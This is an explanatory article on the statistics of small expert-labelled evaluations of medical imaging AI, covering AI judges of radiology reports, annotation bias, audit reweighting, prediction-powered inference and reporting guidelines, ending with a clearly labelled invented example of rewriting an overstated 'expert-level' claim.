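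Some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance, since many of the models had similar scores and only 650 patients took part. But the labels also clearly measure different things. In MIMIC-CXR, labels from the "Findings" section of a report, which describes the image, and the "Impression" section of the same report, which gives the conclusion, had an average kappa of only 0.31.

Fytas and colleagues don't recommend one kind of label for every purpose. Report labels suit a test of whether a program's output matches the conclusion of doctors who knew the patient's history. They are a poor substitute for expert reads for testing whether a program can detect what is on the image, except perhaps for conspicuous findings such as pleural effusion.

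### AI judges of written reports

Checking AI-written reports takes radiologists a lot of time, so a language model, called an AI judge, can rate them instead. Researchers usually validate the judge on a small set of reports that radiologists have already rated. The most common is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in four candidate reports for each of 50 studies. Researchers run the judge on the same reports and calculate how well its scores correlate with the radiologists' error counts.

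The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that the judge and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.60 means that they agree on the order of 80% of pairs.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build a judge that accounts for how much each error matters. It lists the abnormal findings in the reference report and the report being scored, then weights each one 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it affects treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is harmless and expected at the patient's age. The basic score is the weight of the correct findings minus the weight of the invented ones, divided by the total weight in the reference report.

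Suppose the reference report describes a collapsed lung (weight 1) and a nodule (weight 0.5). A candidate report includes the collapsed lung, omits the nodule and adds a pleural effusion (weight 0.5) that is not in the reference. Its score is (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.33. A report that described everything as normal would score 0. The full method also deducts points for errors in detail, such as placing a finding on the wrong side of the chest.

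On ReXVal, CRIMSON's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the four groups of candidate reports, and the tau of GREEN, an older judge, ranged from 0.62 to 0.70. With 50 reports per group, a typical interval extends more than 0.1 on either side, so ReXVal can separate a good judge from a poor one but can hardly rank the best. The four groups use the same 50 studies, so they are not independent tests.

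Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three chest radiologists had agreed on the better report. CRIMSON got all 30 right and GREEN got 10. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the cases test principles the team had built into CRIMSON, such as ignoring normal findings and allowing for the patient's age.

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tried several judges on two other sets. RadEval has 148 chest X-ray studies with radiologists' error counts. RaTE-Eval has 444 test reports from nine types of imaging, each with an expert's overall score from 0 to 5. The team also tested its own judge, VERT, which asks the language model for an overall score directly. The ranges for ReXVal cover the four groups of reports, and the others cover three language models:

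| Judge | ReXVal | RadEval | RaTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON, score | 0.61–0.71 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.22–0.30 |
| GREEN, score | 0.62–0.70 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
| GREEN, number of errors | 0.71–0.80 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.19–0.25 |
| VERT, score | not tested | 0.33–0.37 | 0.43–0.45 |

CRIMSON's tau fell by more than half. Bologna and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the drop, but GREEN's score fell too. A tau of 0.26 means that the judge ranks only 63% of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, compared with 50% by chance.

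The best judge also depends on what the experts recorded. GREEN's error count tracked the experts best on RadEval, where they had counted errors, but was among the worst on RaTE-Eval, where they had given an overall score. Training a judge on expert ratings has the same limitation. A small open model trained on part of RaTE-Eval's 1,486 expert-scored examples reached 0.58 on that set's test reports, the highest of any judge, but only 0.19 on RadEval.

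A judge can have a high tau and still report the wrong number of errors. For example, a judge that reported exactly twice as many errors as the radiologists would have a perfect tau. Most of the judges that Bologna and colleagues tested overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more than six. Supporting a claim such as "1.2 significant errors per report" therefore requires radiologists' own counts.

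Comparisons between programs can also go wrong, because a judge may penalise one kind of mistake more than another. When Bologna and colleagues planted errors in reports, the judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions whenever a report had more than one. If one program tends to invent findings and another tends to omit them, such a judge would score the second higher even if radiologists thought they were equally bad. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) found that language models also struggle to tell clinically significant errors from harmless rewording, which would penalise a program for writing in a different style from the reference report.

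ReXVal is not well suited to finding the cause of these problems. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal records how many significant errors the six radiologists counted but not why they considered them significant. A judge can match the counts for the wrong reasons and then fail on reports from another hospital.

### AI-suggested labels

AI can also propose a label for a radiologist to accept or correct. This should save the most time on outlines, since moving part of a border is quicker than tracing all of it. But a busy radiologist may accept a wrong label that they would not have chosen themselves.

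Radiologists often reject suggested labels. In 62% of the cases the RSNA's readers checked for REVEAL-CXR, most votes were to reject the suggested labels, and the radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study rejected about half the labels. But these figures don't show how many wrong labels the radiologists accepted. Measuring that would require other radiologists to read the same cases without suggestions.

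Small test sets can tolerate more bias from suggested labels than large ones, because their sampling error is larger. Suppose suggestions halve the reading time, so that radiologists can label 200 cases instead of 100. For a program with 80% accuracy, the standard error falls from 4.0 to 2.8 percentage points. If radiologists accept mistaken suggestions and this shifts the score by more than 2.8 points, the total error will typically be larger than with 100 unaided labels. If the set instead grows from 1,000 cases to 2,000, a shift of 0.9 points is enough to cancel the benefit of the extra cases.

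When radiologists review suggested labels, the worst source of suggestions is the program under test, because every mistake they accept is scored as a correct answer. If the program is right on 85 of 100 cases, and radiologists correct ten of its 15 mistakes but accept the other five, its measured accuracy is 90%. Suggestions from an unrelated AI model are safer, although both models may fail on the same misleading images.

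A team can ask radiologists to record their own answer before they see the suggestion, but this gives up much of the time saved. The team can also withhold suggestions on a random part of the set and compare the scores on the two parts. If it withheld them on 50 of 200 cases, the difference in scores would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the comparison would detect only a very strong influence from the suggestions.

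### The London lung-clot audit

Choosing cases well can save more expert time than replacing the experts, as long as the analysis accounts for the selection method. Ambrogio and colleagues tested a commercial program that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans ordered for other reasons. It flagged 93 of 5,042 scans. Two consultant radiologists read all 93 and a random sample of 107 of the 4,949 unflagged scans, without knowing the program's results. A third consultant settled their disagreements. The team excluded one unflagged scan because it showed only the base of the lungs.

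| | Clot | No clot |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all 93 read | 81 | 12 |
| Not flagged, 106 read | 3 | 103 |

Ambrogio and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.4% (81 of 84), with an interval from 89.9% to 99.3%. They give the same figure for the whole group of 5,042 scans, which assumes that none of the roughly 4,840 unread scans contained a clot. That is very unlikely, since three of the 106 randomly chosen scans contained one.

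Estimating the sensitivity for the whole hospital requires weighting each scan by the number of scans it represents. Radiologists read every flagged scan, so each of those counts once. Each of the 107 unflagged scans represents about 46 in the hospital, or 47 after the exclusion. The three missed clots in the sample therefore give an estimate of about 140 missed clots in the hospital, and an estimated sensitivity of 81 / (81 + 140), or 37%.

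A single scan can change this estimate enormously:

| Missed clots among the 106 | Estimated missed clots in the hospital | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 47 | 63% |
| 2 | 93 | 46% |
| 3 (actual result) | 140 | 37% |

A rate of three in 106 has a 95% interval from 1.0% to 8.0%. That corresponds to about 48 to 395 missed clots, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 17% to 63%.

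Other evidence supports the upper end of that range. If the program had missed 140 clots, 4.4% of the patients would have had a clot. Most of the earlier studies that Ambrogio and colleagues cite found rates between 1.3% and 2.6%, and one found 4.0%. If the rate were 2.6%, the program would have missed about 50 clots and its sensitivity would be 62%. The radiologists also noted that one of the three missed scans showed the remains of an old clot and another showed a tumour growing into the artery. If neither counts as a clot the program was meant to find, the estimate is 63%. Both estimates are still far below 96.4%.

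Even if the radiologists had found no clots in the 106 unflagged scans, the miss rate could still have been as high as 2.8% by the rule of three, or about 140 missed clots. To show that the program had missed no more than nine clots, and so had a sensitivity of at least 90%, they would have had to read about 1,300 unflagged scans without finding a clot. Reading each scan twice, at 5.9 minutes per read, would have taken about 250 hours.

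The audit does support two other claims. The radiologists read all 93 scans the program flagged and 81 of the flags were right (87%), so this figure needs no weighting. Weighted specificity is 99.8%, the same as the published figure, because even 140 missed clots would hardly change the number of patients without clots. Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the number of missed clots because they reviewed only about 2% of the unflagged scans.

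The team could have used those 106 reads better by first dividing the unflagged scans into more and less suspicious groups, which is known as stratified sampling. The hospital's own reports offered a cheap way to do this. The original reports had mentioned 70 of the 81 clots that the program found, so a search of the reports on unflagged scans might well have turned up some that it missed. The estimate for the hospital is then the sum, over the groups, of each group's size times the share of clots in its sample. Its standard error is

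√[sum of (group size)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

where *p* is the share of scans with a clot in each group and *n* is the number of scans read from it.

Suppose the program missed 50 clots, 45 of them among 500 suspicious unflagged scans. With 106 reads drawn at random from all the unflagged scans, the estimated number of missed clots has a standard error of 48. With 53 reads from the suspicious scans and 53 from the rest, the standard error is 28. Random sampling would need almost three times as many reads to match that.

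Stratifying is less useful for ruling out a large number of hidden misses. If the radiologists read 53 of the 4,448 ordinary-looking scans and found nothing, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 250 missed clots among the rest. Researchers can use cheap labels to choose which scans to read first, but they need to read many of the other scans to show that the labels missed few clots.

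### Combining an AI judge with a few expert labels

The weighted count for London starts with the program's 93 flags, takes away 12 false alarms and adds an estimated 140 missed clots. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects an AI judge in much the same way. The judge marks a program's answers on many cases, experts mark a small random sample, and the estimate is

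judge's average on the many cases + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the few

Suppose the judge marks 84% of a program's answers as right over 10,000 cases. On another 100 cases, which experts also mark, the judge accepts seven answers that the experts reject and rejects three that they accept. The average correction is (3 − 7) / 100, or −4 percentage points, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. A biased judge does not bias this estimate, because the correction uses the experts' marks to estimate the judge's bias and remove it.

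The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the experts differ. The variance of the estimate is

variance of judge's marks / number of judged cases + variance of corrections / number of expert cases

Suppose a program is 80% accurate and a judge matches the experts on 90% of cases, with its errors evenly split between too generous and too harsh. The variance of the judge's marks is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16, and the variance of the corrections is 0.10. With 10,000 judged cases and 100 expert labels, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.16/10,000 + 0.10/100, or 0.001016. Its standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 expert labels alone. Matching that precision with only expert labels, whose variance is 0.16 divided by their number, would take about 157 of them.

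A worse judge can do harm. If it matches the experts on only 80% of cases, the corrections vary more than the experts' marks do, and the estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. A later version of the method prevents this by multiplying the judge's marks by a weight, which is close to zero if the judge is useless. The table shows how many ordinary expert labels the 100 are worth:

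| Judge matches experts on | Basic method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 310 | 339 |
| 90% | 157 | 188 |
| 80% | 79 | 116 |
| 70% | 53 | 100 |

A match of 70% is worth nothing here because a judge that accepted a random 80% of answers would match the experts on 68%.

Matching experts on 90% of cases is a demanding standard, since the two radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's study gave the same verdict on only about 80% of X-rays. A judge that behaved like a second radiologist would make 100 expert labels only about as useful as 116. A judge might do much better on easier questions, where radiologists rarely disagree.

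The expert sample also has to be drawn at random from the same kind of patients as the judged cases. If researchers enrich it with difficult cases, they have to weight the corrections, as in the London audit. The method corrects the judge only towards the experts' labels, so any expert mistakes stay in the estimate. With 100 expert labels and a 90% match, the correction depends on about ten disagreements, so its confidence interval can be unreliable.

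### More cases or more reads per case?

A team with 300 reads to spend could label 300 cases once or 100 cases three times. If the score is a simple average over reads, such as the average grade that radiologists give to AI-written reports, more cases are always better. For a total of *R* reads with *k* per case, the variance of the average is

(*k* × case variance + read variance) / *R*

Case variance measures differences between cases, and read variance measures how much radiologists differ on the same case. Only the case variance is multiplied by *k*, so the total is smallest when each case is read once (*k* = 1). If the case variance is 0.10 and the read variance is 0.06, 300 single reads give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for three reads of 100 cases. The single reads should come from several radiologists, because one unusually strict reader could otherwise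 shift the score.

When radiologists supply the reference standard, extra reads of each case become valuable because a majority label is wrong less often than a single read. If each radiologist is right on 90% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right on 97.2%. The table compares ways to use 300 such reads on a yes/no question. It also assumes that program A has a true accuracy of 95% and program B 90%, that they disagree on 11% of cases, and that their mistakes are independent of the radiologists'.

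| Use of 300 reads | Cases | A's measured accuracy (standard error) | A's measured lead (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read per case | 300 | 86.0% (2.0) | 4.0 points (1.9) |
| Three reads, majority label | 100 | 92.5% (2.6) | 4.7 points (3.3) |
| Two reads, a third if they differ | 137 | 92.5% (2.3) | 4.7 points (2.8) |

Single reads make A look nine points worse than it is, and adding cases would not fix that. To measure a program's accuracy, the team should use majority labels. But single reads are the best option for comparing A with B. Wrong labels lower both programs' scores, so most of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With single reads, the lead is 2.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.4 with three reads per case. This does not hold if one of the programs makes the same mistakes as the radiologists.

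Using a third reader only when the first two disagree is better than having three readers read every case. It gives the same majority labels for a yes/no question and saves enough reads to label 37 more cases. It loses only a little information about how often radiologists disagree.

*Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model Llama 3.1 could pick out facts from Dutch brain scan reports, such as whether the patient had had a small stroke. Trained medical students annotated 947 reports, most of them only once. Two of the students independently annotated a random 100, then settled their differences in consultation with a neuroradiologist.

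The additional reports mattered most for rare findings. Four of the 100 twice-read reports mentioned a stroke in the brain's outer layer, compared with 35 of all 947. Only one of the 100 mentioned superficial siderosis, a deposit of iron left by bleeding, compared with 17 of all 947. If the team had annotated only the 100 reports, it could have learned almost nothing about whether the model recognises either finding.

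To test whether single reads were good enough, Mouheb and colleagues scored the model on the 100 reports against the agreed answers and against the answers of one randomly chosen student per report. They repeated this on 500 bootstrap samples. The model generally scored higher against the agreed answers, but for most variables the difference was modest and the intervals largely overlapped. The team concluded that single reads give comparable results.

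That conclusion is reasonable for this task, although overlapping intervals from 100 reports are weak evidence that two scores are the same. Each report had both kinds of answer, so an interval for the difference would have been more informative. The result probably doesn't carry over to images, because the students were reading text and agreed well on most variables. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, people reading reports had a kappa of at least 0.80 on each of the four common findings, while radiologists reading the images had 0.67 for pleural effusion and only 0.15 for atelectasis (a partly airless lung). When kappa is that low, a label from a single reader depends heavily on who that reader is.

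For images like these, a fixed rule can sometimes replace the adjudicator. Fytas and colleagues compared several ways of combining two radiologists' labels with a senior radiologist's decisions. Calling a finding present if either radiologist saw it gave a kappa of about 0.90 for both atelectasis and consolidation. Requiring both to see it gave 0.21 for atelectasis and 0.57 for consolidation. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each reader's error rates, did little better, with 0.23 and 0.60.

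The senior radiologist had evidently sided with whoever saw the finding in nearly every dispute. Another adjudicator might be stricter, so before choosing a rule, a team needs an adjudicator to settle a random sample of the team's own disputes. If one rule closely matches those decisions, the team can apply it to the remaining disputes and use the adjudicator's time for new cases.

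## What should a report on a small evaluation state?

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) checked all 221 image segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Most claimed to outperform existing methods, but 54.8% gave a model's average score with no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval.

About a fifth of the papers reported a standard deviation. Readers can calculate a rough confidence interval from the standard deviation across cases and the number of cases. However, 62% of the papers that reported a standard deviation didn't explain how it was calculated, so it might describe variation between repeated training runs rather than between cases.

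### Reconstructing the missing intervals

To find out how wide the intervals would have been, the team estimated the missing standard deviations from the average Dice scores. In results from an earlier competition, the two followed a curve:

ln(standard deviation) = 2.0310 + 0.0726*D* − 0.0008*D*²

Here *D* is the average Dice score as a percentage. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 15 points for an average of 80 and about 8 points for an average of 90. With 62 test cases, the intervals would extend roughly four and two points either side. (These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.)

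In the 77 papers that gave enough information, the winning method's confidence interval had a median width of 0.03, while its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's average fell inside the winner's interval. A paired comparison might still support the claim that the winner was better. But Christodoulou and colleagues argue that researchers who think a gain of 0.01 matters should also care that the score is uncertain by more than that.

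Individual reconstructed intervals may be inaccurate. When the team tested the formula on 56 other competitions, the median error in an interval's width was only 0.0024. But the published interquartile range of the errors, 0.0097 to 0.0422, can't be right because it excludes the median; a minus sign may be missing. If the upper figure is correct, a quarter of the errors were larger than the width of a typical interval.

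The group's 2025 survey, by Christodoulou and colleagues, added classification papers from the same conference. Among papers that reported any uncertainty, 12% of those on classification and 1% of those on outlining gave confidence intervals. Over half the papers reported no uncertainty, so at most about seven of the 126 classification papers gave an interval.

Practice may have improved since 2023, but probably not everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of dental research, found that only one study justified its sample size and that few estimated uncertainty. Reporting on the experts has been weak too. *Comparative Performance of Deep Learning and Radiologists for the Diagnosis and Localization*, a 2022 review of eight prostate MRI studies, found that six gave too little information about how they measured or reduced disagreement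 between readers.

MICCAI's checklist already asked for a measure of variation alongside the average, but more than half the outlining papers left it out, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain these gaps.

### What is required and what is recommended

The most detailed official advice in the United States is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft for companies that want to sell AI medical devices. Finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). A year earlier, it was on a second-priority list.

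The FDA's draft guidance will not be binding even when it is final. According to the draft, "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required, and companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's final guidance on software that detects abnormalities on radiology images, also consists of recommendations. Legal requirements come from statutes and regulations, including rules for particular types of device. André and colleagues write that the FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals, but the draft only recommends them.

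The draft is quite firm about statistics, though. It advises companies to justify the sample size, set the criteria for success before the study, and base the main conclusions on 95% confidence intervals. A company might, for example, have to show that the lower limit of the interval for sensitivity is above a target it chose in advance. The draft calls conclusions based on the measured score alone "not generally acceptable" in the main analysis. It also advises companies to account for repeated observations of the same patient.

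When clinicians supply the reference standard, the FDA recommends that companies describe:

- how many clinicians took part and what qualifications they had
- what information they saw and how they graded the cases
- whether they worked independently and how the company settled disagreements
- how much the clinicians' answers varied, and how uncertain the reference standard is.

The main evidence for programs that help doctors interpret images is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the program. Health authorities often expect every reader to read every case, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Advice on programs that write whole reports is less developed. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still seeking comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale.

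Reporting guidelines for academic papers are binding only if a journal or conference enforces them. CLAIM 2024, a 44-item checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers the reference standard, who annotated the test set, variation between and within readers, and the intended sample size. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents STARD-AI as a minimum set of criteria. It builds on the STARD 2015 statement, under which researchers should report the intended sample size and the precision of each accuracy estimate. Under TRIPOD+AI, which is for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, researchers should also justify the sample size and give confidence intervals.

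Reporting checklist items are requests for information, so a study can comply and still be weak. The form for *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has a column for the page on which each item appears. An author could fill in the entry for sample size with the page where the paper states that the team used every case it had.

### What the guidelines leave open

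None of these guidelines specifies how much disagreement between experts is too much. The FDA draft recommends checking whether variation is within "commonly accepted standards" for the task, but for many findings no such standard exists. The draft sets no minimum number of readers or minimum kappa, and it doesn't explain how to include disagreement in the confidence interval for a program's score. A company could therefore report a kappa of 0.40 alongside a narrow interval calculated as if every label were correct.

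The choice of interval method is similarly open. André and colleagues present their simulations as groundwork for future consensus guidelines on reporting uncertainty.

More guidelines may not help much by themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) assessed 16 guidance documents and gave them a median score of 86% for clarity but only 35% for the rigour of their development. People can also disagree about whether a paper has followed a guideline. *AID-RT*, a proposal for documenting AI in radiotherapy, reports that when six researchers applied TRIPOD and PROBAST, a related tool for judging bias, to ten papers, their agreement was no better than chance. Ten papers is a small sample, but the result suggests that items requiring plain counts will work better than items requiring judgment.

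### A short reporting list

A paper is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place, as the statistician Gary Collins (2025) points out in a talk on prediction models. For a small evaluation with expert labels, readers need at least the following:

1. The number of patients, the number of positive cases of each finding, and how the team found and selected them.
2. The number of cases left out, including images the program rejected.
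3. Who read which cases, with what training and information, and whether they had seen the program's output.
4. The rule for settling disagreements, and how many cases it decided.
5. Agreement between readers before any discussion, separately for each finding, with a confidence interval.
6. An interval for every main score, with the name of the method and the unit of resampling, such as patients or images.
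7. For any comparison, the difference on the same cases with its own interval, and the number of cases that only one side got right.
8. Which analyses the team planned before seeing the results, and how many versions of the model it tried on the test cases.
9. A file of the individual reads, with one row per case.

A report should state how many images the program rejected, because rejecting hard cases can raise the program's score. Suppose a program rejects eight of 100 X-rays as too poor to read and is right on 85 of the other 92. Its accuracy is 92% on the X-rays it read, but 85% if all eight rejections count as errors. The FDA draft recommends this kind of worst-case calculation.

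Most of the list follows the FDA draft and CLAIM. The file of individual reads goes further than the draft, which concerns what companies tell the agency. Other researchers could use the file to calculate a different agreement measure, treat the votes as soft labels, or run a paired test against a new model. The file needs no images, which should make privacy easier to protect, and for 100 cases and three readers it would fit on a few pages.

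### Rewriting "expert-level accuracy (92%)"

Suppose a paper's abstract ends with "our model reaches expert-level accuracy (92%)". The study is invented, as are all its numbers. Three radiologists independently read 100 chest X-rays, each from a different patient at one hospital, and their majority label was the reference standard:

| Radiologists who saw a collapsed lung | Cases | Model right |
|---|---|---|
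| All three | 22 | 20 |
| Two | 8 | 6 |
| One | 8 | 7 |
| None | 62 | 59 |
| Total | 100 | 92 |

The 92% accuracy is correct, with a Wilson interval from 85% to 96%. But the test set has 30 positive cases and 70 negative ones because the team searched for positives. The model found 26 of the 30 collapsed lungs and wrongly flagged four of the 70 negatives. At the same rates, more than half of its flags would be wrong in a hospital where 5% of patients had a collapsed lung.

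The claim of "expert-level" performance is harder to defend. The radiologists matched the majority label on 94.7% of cases on average, because one of them was outvoted in each of the 16 split cases. But each radiologist had helped set that label, so their average isn't comparable with the model's 92%.

It is fairer to compare how often the model agrees with individual radiologists with how often they agree with one another. The model agreed with all three radiologists on 79 of the 84 unanimous cases. On each of the 16 split cases, only one of the three pairs of radiologists agreed. The model agreed with two of the three radiologists on 13 of these cases and with one on the other three. Overall, the model agreed with a radiologist 88.7% of the time, and the radiologists agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. The difference is −0.7 points, with an interval from about −6 to 4.

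An abstract that matches this evidence would read something like this:

> In a pilot study of 100 chest X-rays from one hospital, selected to include many collapsed lungs, the model found 26 of 30 collapsed lungs (sensitivity 87%, 95% interval 70% to 95%). It correctly cleared 66 of the other 70 patients (specificity 94%, 86% to 98%). The reference standard was the majority label of three radiologists, who were unanimous on 84 cases (Fleiss' kappa 0.75, 0.63 to 0.86). The model agreed with these radiologists about as often as they agreed with one another (difference −0.7 points, −6 to 4). The study was too small to rule out a difference of five points, and its results may not apply to other radiologists.

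In the methods section, the team would add that it used Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity, that it calculated the other two intervals using large-sample formulas with patients as the unit, and that it had not planned the comparison with individual radiologists. A reader could then see that the model is promising but might miss between one in 20 and nearly one in three collapsed lungs.

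The new version still can't account for collapsed lungs that all three radiologists missed.

### Would this shut out small studies?

Researchers who work on rare diseases, or in hospitals with few radiologists, could reasonably object that such demands favour wealthy groups. If editors insist on narrow intervals, a team with 20 positive cases may be unable to publish, even if those are the only 20 cases anyone has collected. Small studies can show that a program fails badly or that a labelling question is too vague, and later reviews can combine their cases.

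Nothing on the list requires more cases, and most of it is counts the team already has. Measuring agreement takes extra reads if the team planned only one per case, but it can limit them to a random sample. If the set includes every available case, the report can honestly give that as the reason for its size, and readers can see from the interval how imprecise the result is.

A team can also publish a small evaluation as a pilot. In its draft, the FDA takes a similar view of data from a single hospital, calling it "a useful starting place" but generally not enough to represent the patients who will use a device. The evidence a company needs depends on what it wants to claim. For example, the FDA doesn't expect every subgroup to be large enough for a statistical test unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

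A pilot also helps in planning the next study. In the invented study, the team would need roughly 178 positive cases, six times as many as the pilot had, to estimate sensitivity with an interval of about five points either side. To show that the model agrees with the same three radiologists about as well as they agree with each other, within a margin of five points, the team would need only about 200 cases in total, provided the two levels of agreement are truly equal. The team can therefore choose the next study according to which claim matters more.

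The objection is stronger as a point about incentives. An author who writes "70% to 95%" may lose out to one who writes "expert-level" about the same data, and a checklist won't change that if reviewers reward the bolder claim. Editors could help by accepting pilots on the quality of their methods and asking authors to remove claims that the intervals don't support, including "expert-level" in the title of a pilot.
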